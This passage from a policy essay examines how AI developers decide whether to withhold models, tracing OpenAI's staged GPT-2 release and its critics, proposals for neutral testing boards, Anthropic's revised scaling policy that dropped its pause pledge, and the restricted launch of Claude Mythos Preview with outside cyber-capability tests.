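One decision is also a very small sample. An observer would need to see a developer hold back in about 29 cases out of 29 to be 95% confident that it does so at least 90% of the time, because a developer that held back exactly 90% of the time would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of producing the same record. This calculation assumes that the cases are alike and that nobody selected them for their outcome, but people discuss GPT-2 because OpenAI withheld it.

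The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions: that developers would recognise a dangerous model when they had one, and that enough of them would hold back that the others could not undo the effect. The second is doubtful, since two students published a comparable model while OpenAI was still withholding GPT-2. The first depends on how developers decide whether a model is dangerous.

### How OpenAI made its decision

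OpenAI judged the risk in February, chose who could test the larger models, interpreted their results and set the release dates. It took advice, but nobody outside the company could overrule it.

EFF objected to this arrangement within weeks. It complained, accurately, that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks and no rigorous assessment. In its February post, OpenAI gave each of four malicious uses a single line, and did not estimate how likely any of them was or how much GPT-2 would add to what spammers could already do. EFF argued that independent researchers could not study these risks, or look for remedies, without the model. It also doubted that any single organisation could objectively evaluate the ethical and policy effects of its own work, and wanted labs to consult a broader group of researchers and policy experts first.

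EFF's remedy is less convincing than its criticism. EFF thought OpenAI should have defaulted to openness if it was unsure. But publication is irreversible, so a lab that publishes while the field is still working out a procedure makes the decision before that procedure can apply. EFF added that waiting would only increase the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the research while the public remained ignorant of it. It may be right about powerful institutions, but it ignored people who could use a model but not train one. EFF's proposal to give academics the full model was better, and OpenAI adopted a narrow version of it in May.

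That month OpenAI also listed the factors behind its decision to release the 345-million-parameter model. They included the ease of misuse, the likelihood of replication, the demand for beneficial uses, and the views of outside experts. Critics could now argue with OpenAI's reasons, but it did not explain how it weighed them or name any finding that would make it stop, and it admitted it was still uncertain about some of the factors. Two careful people could apply this list to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. OpenAI nearly did so itself when it treated readers' trust in the model's stories as a reason for caution in August and a reason for release in November.

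A threshold set in advance would have made the process easier to check. OpenAI could have announced in May that it would withhold the full model if readers found its stories more credible than the next-largest model's by some stated amount. Any such threshold would have been partly arbitrary, but OpenAI would have had to choose it before seeing the results, and outsiders could then have judged whether OpenAI followed it.

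OpenAI had promised in May to share its "heuristics for release decisions" after six months. Its report contains a good deal of evidence about misuse and detection, but no such heuristics. Solaiman and colleagues write that weighing harms and benefits before publication was difficult, and that there was "an urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks". They also wanted labs to talk to each other more, because OpenAI had not known before its announcement whether or how soon others would publish similar models. These admissions are to OpenAI's credit, but they also mean that it had completed four releases without the kind of framework it thought such decisions required.

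### A neutral board to choose the testers

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from a research centre at Stanford University, proposes a way to address part of this problem. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-2's successors, that people adapt to many tasks. The report recommends that outsiders audit companies' private models during a staged release, and that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. A developer that chooses the testers itself invites accusations of favouritism and of manipulating how the public sees its product. Those testers may also fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. The report suggests that a "staged release board", or federal auditors, could bring in people from more disciplines and remove that fear.

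Such a board might have given researchers access to GPT-2 as early as reporters got it, offered GROVER's developers more than a restricted demonstration, and reviewed the partners' manuscripts in OpenAI's place.

But the board would choose only the testers. The developer would still decide whether their findings were bad enough to stop a release, and could refuse to deal with the board unless a government required it to. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* acknowledges that AI research had nothing like medicine's regulators and ethics-review procedures. The centre that produced it also received funding from Google and Microsoft, though not directly for this work, which suggests that neutral board members might be hard to find.

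Wider access makes a leak more likely, too. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A board would have to weigh the value of each additional tester against that risk, which would have been hard to do for GPT-2.

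*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) goes somewhat further, proposing that trusted outsiders assess a model's safety before its release, or at least check the developer's own assessment. It gives the early example of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before OpenAI released it. An audit like this gives the developer better information, but whether it limits the developer depends on who has the authority to act on a bad result.

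### Who followed OpenAI's example

OpenAI wanted other labs to become more careful, and some of them did. Solaiman and colleagues report that GROVER's developers released their models in steps, studied possible attacks in depth and discussed their findings with OpenAI. Hugging Face kept some of its internal language models private and published guidance on the limitations of chatbots. Several companies also tried procedures based on the Partnership on AI's work on publication norms. Salesforce did so when it decided to publish its CTRL model. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a steering committee from the Partnership to help design a contest for detecting faked videos.

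OpenAI compiled this list and had an interest in showing its own influence. Some of these companies also gave up very little. Salesforce went through its review and then published the full model. AI21 pointed out that its text-generation demo used a model the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. A developer that limits itself to what others have already published can move to a larger model whenever someone else publishes one.

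Still, OpenAI's example influenced others. Connor Leahy cancelled the release of his copy because of a norm only about four months old. Nobody could have forced him to, and nobody could stop the Brown University students from publishing theirs. Developers can hold back out of fear of embarrassment as well as goodwill, as NVIDIA apparently did when it withheld the weights of its much larger model, but that fear depends on reporters and researchers continuing to pay attention.

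Hugging Face's later experience showed that a recommendation can achieve little. The company encouraged people who uploaded models to its website to describe the models' biases and social effects, but did not require it, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that few did. A machine-learning conference had more success because researchers wanted it to accept their papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers had reviewed them. But a company that does not need a conference's approval can still release its model's weights.

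EFF had feared that OpenAI's decision would make secrecy respectable among large companies. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, found in 2023 that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, had closed or limited access to language models more often since GPT-2. This fits EFF's prediction, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 caused the change or that the companies were being careful, since they also had products to protect. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that staged release never caught on, and that companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then launched them. Solaiman also found that no body yet set standards for responsible release, so each developer decided for itself.

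### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic tried to make these decisions more predictable by publishing its rules before it needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first company framework of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for any model that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. If the company could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

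The policy had some success. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated for the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original announcement, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these voluntary frameworks when they began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

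On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. It gave several reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended.
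- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".
- If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

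Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the last reason more bluntly to Time magazine. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that the company did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic also argued the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

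An invented example shows how the argument about competitors works. Suppose a developer with one rival values the possible outcomes as follows: 4 if both hold back, 3 if only it proceeds, 2 if both proceed, and 0 if only it holds back. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the developer does better by holding back when

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), which means q > 2/3.

The developer would like both to stop, but it needs to be fairly sure that the other will. Suppose it has five rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement by proceeding. Even if each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, so the developer proceeds. A reliable agreement would solve its problem. But if proceeding alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the developer would proceed whatever it expected of the others, and only outside enforcement could stop it. Anthropic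 presents itself as willing to accept strict limits if its competitors do too. A company that would proceed regardless could say the same thing, so we can't tell from Anthropic's statements alone whether a voluntary agreement would be enough.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the pledge had been. Williams and Freund point out that even the first version contained an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post quoted an earlier statement that developers would delay deployment or development "if needed",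 and found it odd to read this as applying only if others delayed too. Williams and Freund think that many people believed the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

They were initially unhappy with the change but came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not honour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciated the company's honesty, but concluded that it had basically given up hard limits on releasing models in favour of arguments that it found reasonable itself. Anthropic's honesty about the change is a good reason to believe its other statements, but it doesn't replace the limits.

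Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and turned several of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to publish a list of safety goals, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These give outsiders much more to examine than OpenAI offered in February 2019. But the goals are not binding, Anthropic grades its own progress towards them, and the policy requires outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause would.

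Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels of risk, where the safeguards would be hardest to provide, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. The company was free to withdraw the pledge, and did so as keeping it began to look more difficult. This timing is evidence against the idea that developers will hold back more reliably as the stakes grow.

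### Mythos Preview and the value of outside tests

Six weeks later Anthropic held a model back anyway. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and wrote in the model's safety report that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. The main concern was hacking. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others to find and fix flaws in important software.

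Commentators quickly brought up GPT-2. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described the launch as "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", but allowed that the caution might be justified. The Decoder saw a major difference in the evidence. Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on Firefox flaws, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

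Delay was also more useful in this case. Software makers can patch the flaws that Mythos finds, so giving them the model early may reduce the danger before others have similar tools. No company could issue a patch for convincing fake news, as EFF had pointed out in 2019. Anthropic also explained how it chose its partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the announcement Willison quotes, Anthropic also said that it would try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model before a wider release.

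Anthropic had a published policy, but its decision resembled OpenAI's in that no published rule required it. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the company's statement that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Williams and Freund had noticed that version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. Six weeks after removing them, the company was worried enough about hacking to withhold its best model. This is probably the best recent support for the claim that developers will hold back when the stakes are higher. But outsiders can't use the policy to predict whether Anthropic would do the same next time.

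The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results. No outside organisation had done this for GPT-2 by February 2019. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

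These results make it very hard to argue that Anthropic invented the model's abilities for publicity. They are imprecise, though, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The institute acknowledged the other limits. Its simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

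The test also does not settle whether withholding Mythos was necessary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, restricting Mythos achieved less, much as withholding GPT-2 achieved less once others had published similar models. An outside tester can measure a model's abilities more credibly than its developer can, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unpublished model. The British institute also did not decide who could use Mythos.

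Anthropic released this class of model to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Its safety report describes one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic had announced in April that it was working on safeguards for this purpose, so the speed is not suspicious in itself. But the British institute's April test could not show whether the safeguards were good enough, because it measured what Mythos could do when someone directed it to attack, not how well safeguards would prevent people from directing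 it that way.

A smaller dispute concerned whether Anthropic had followed its own new rules. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, alleges that the company missed a reporting requirement, because some partners seem to have had the model well before 7 April. That depends on whether giving partners the model counted as a "public deployment". Anthropic promised to show the redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos to some external reviewers, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But Anthropic wrote the reporting requirement itself and could change it.
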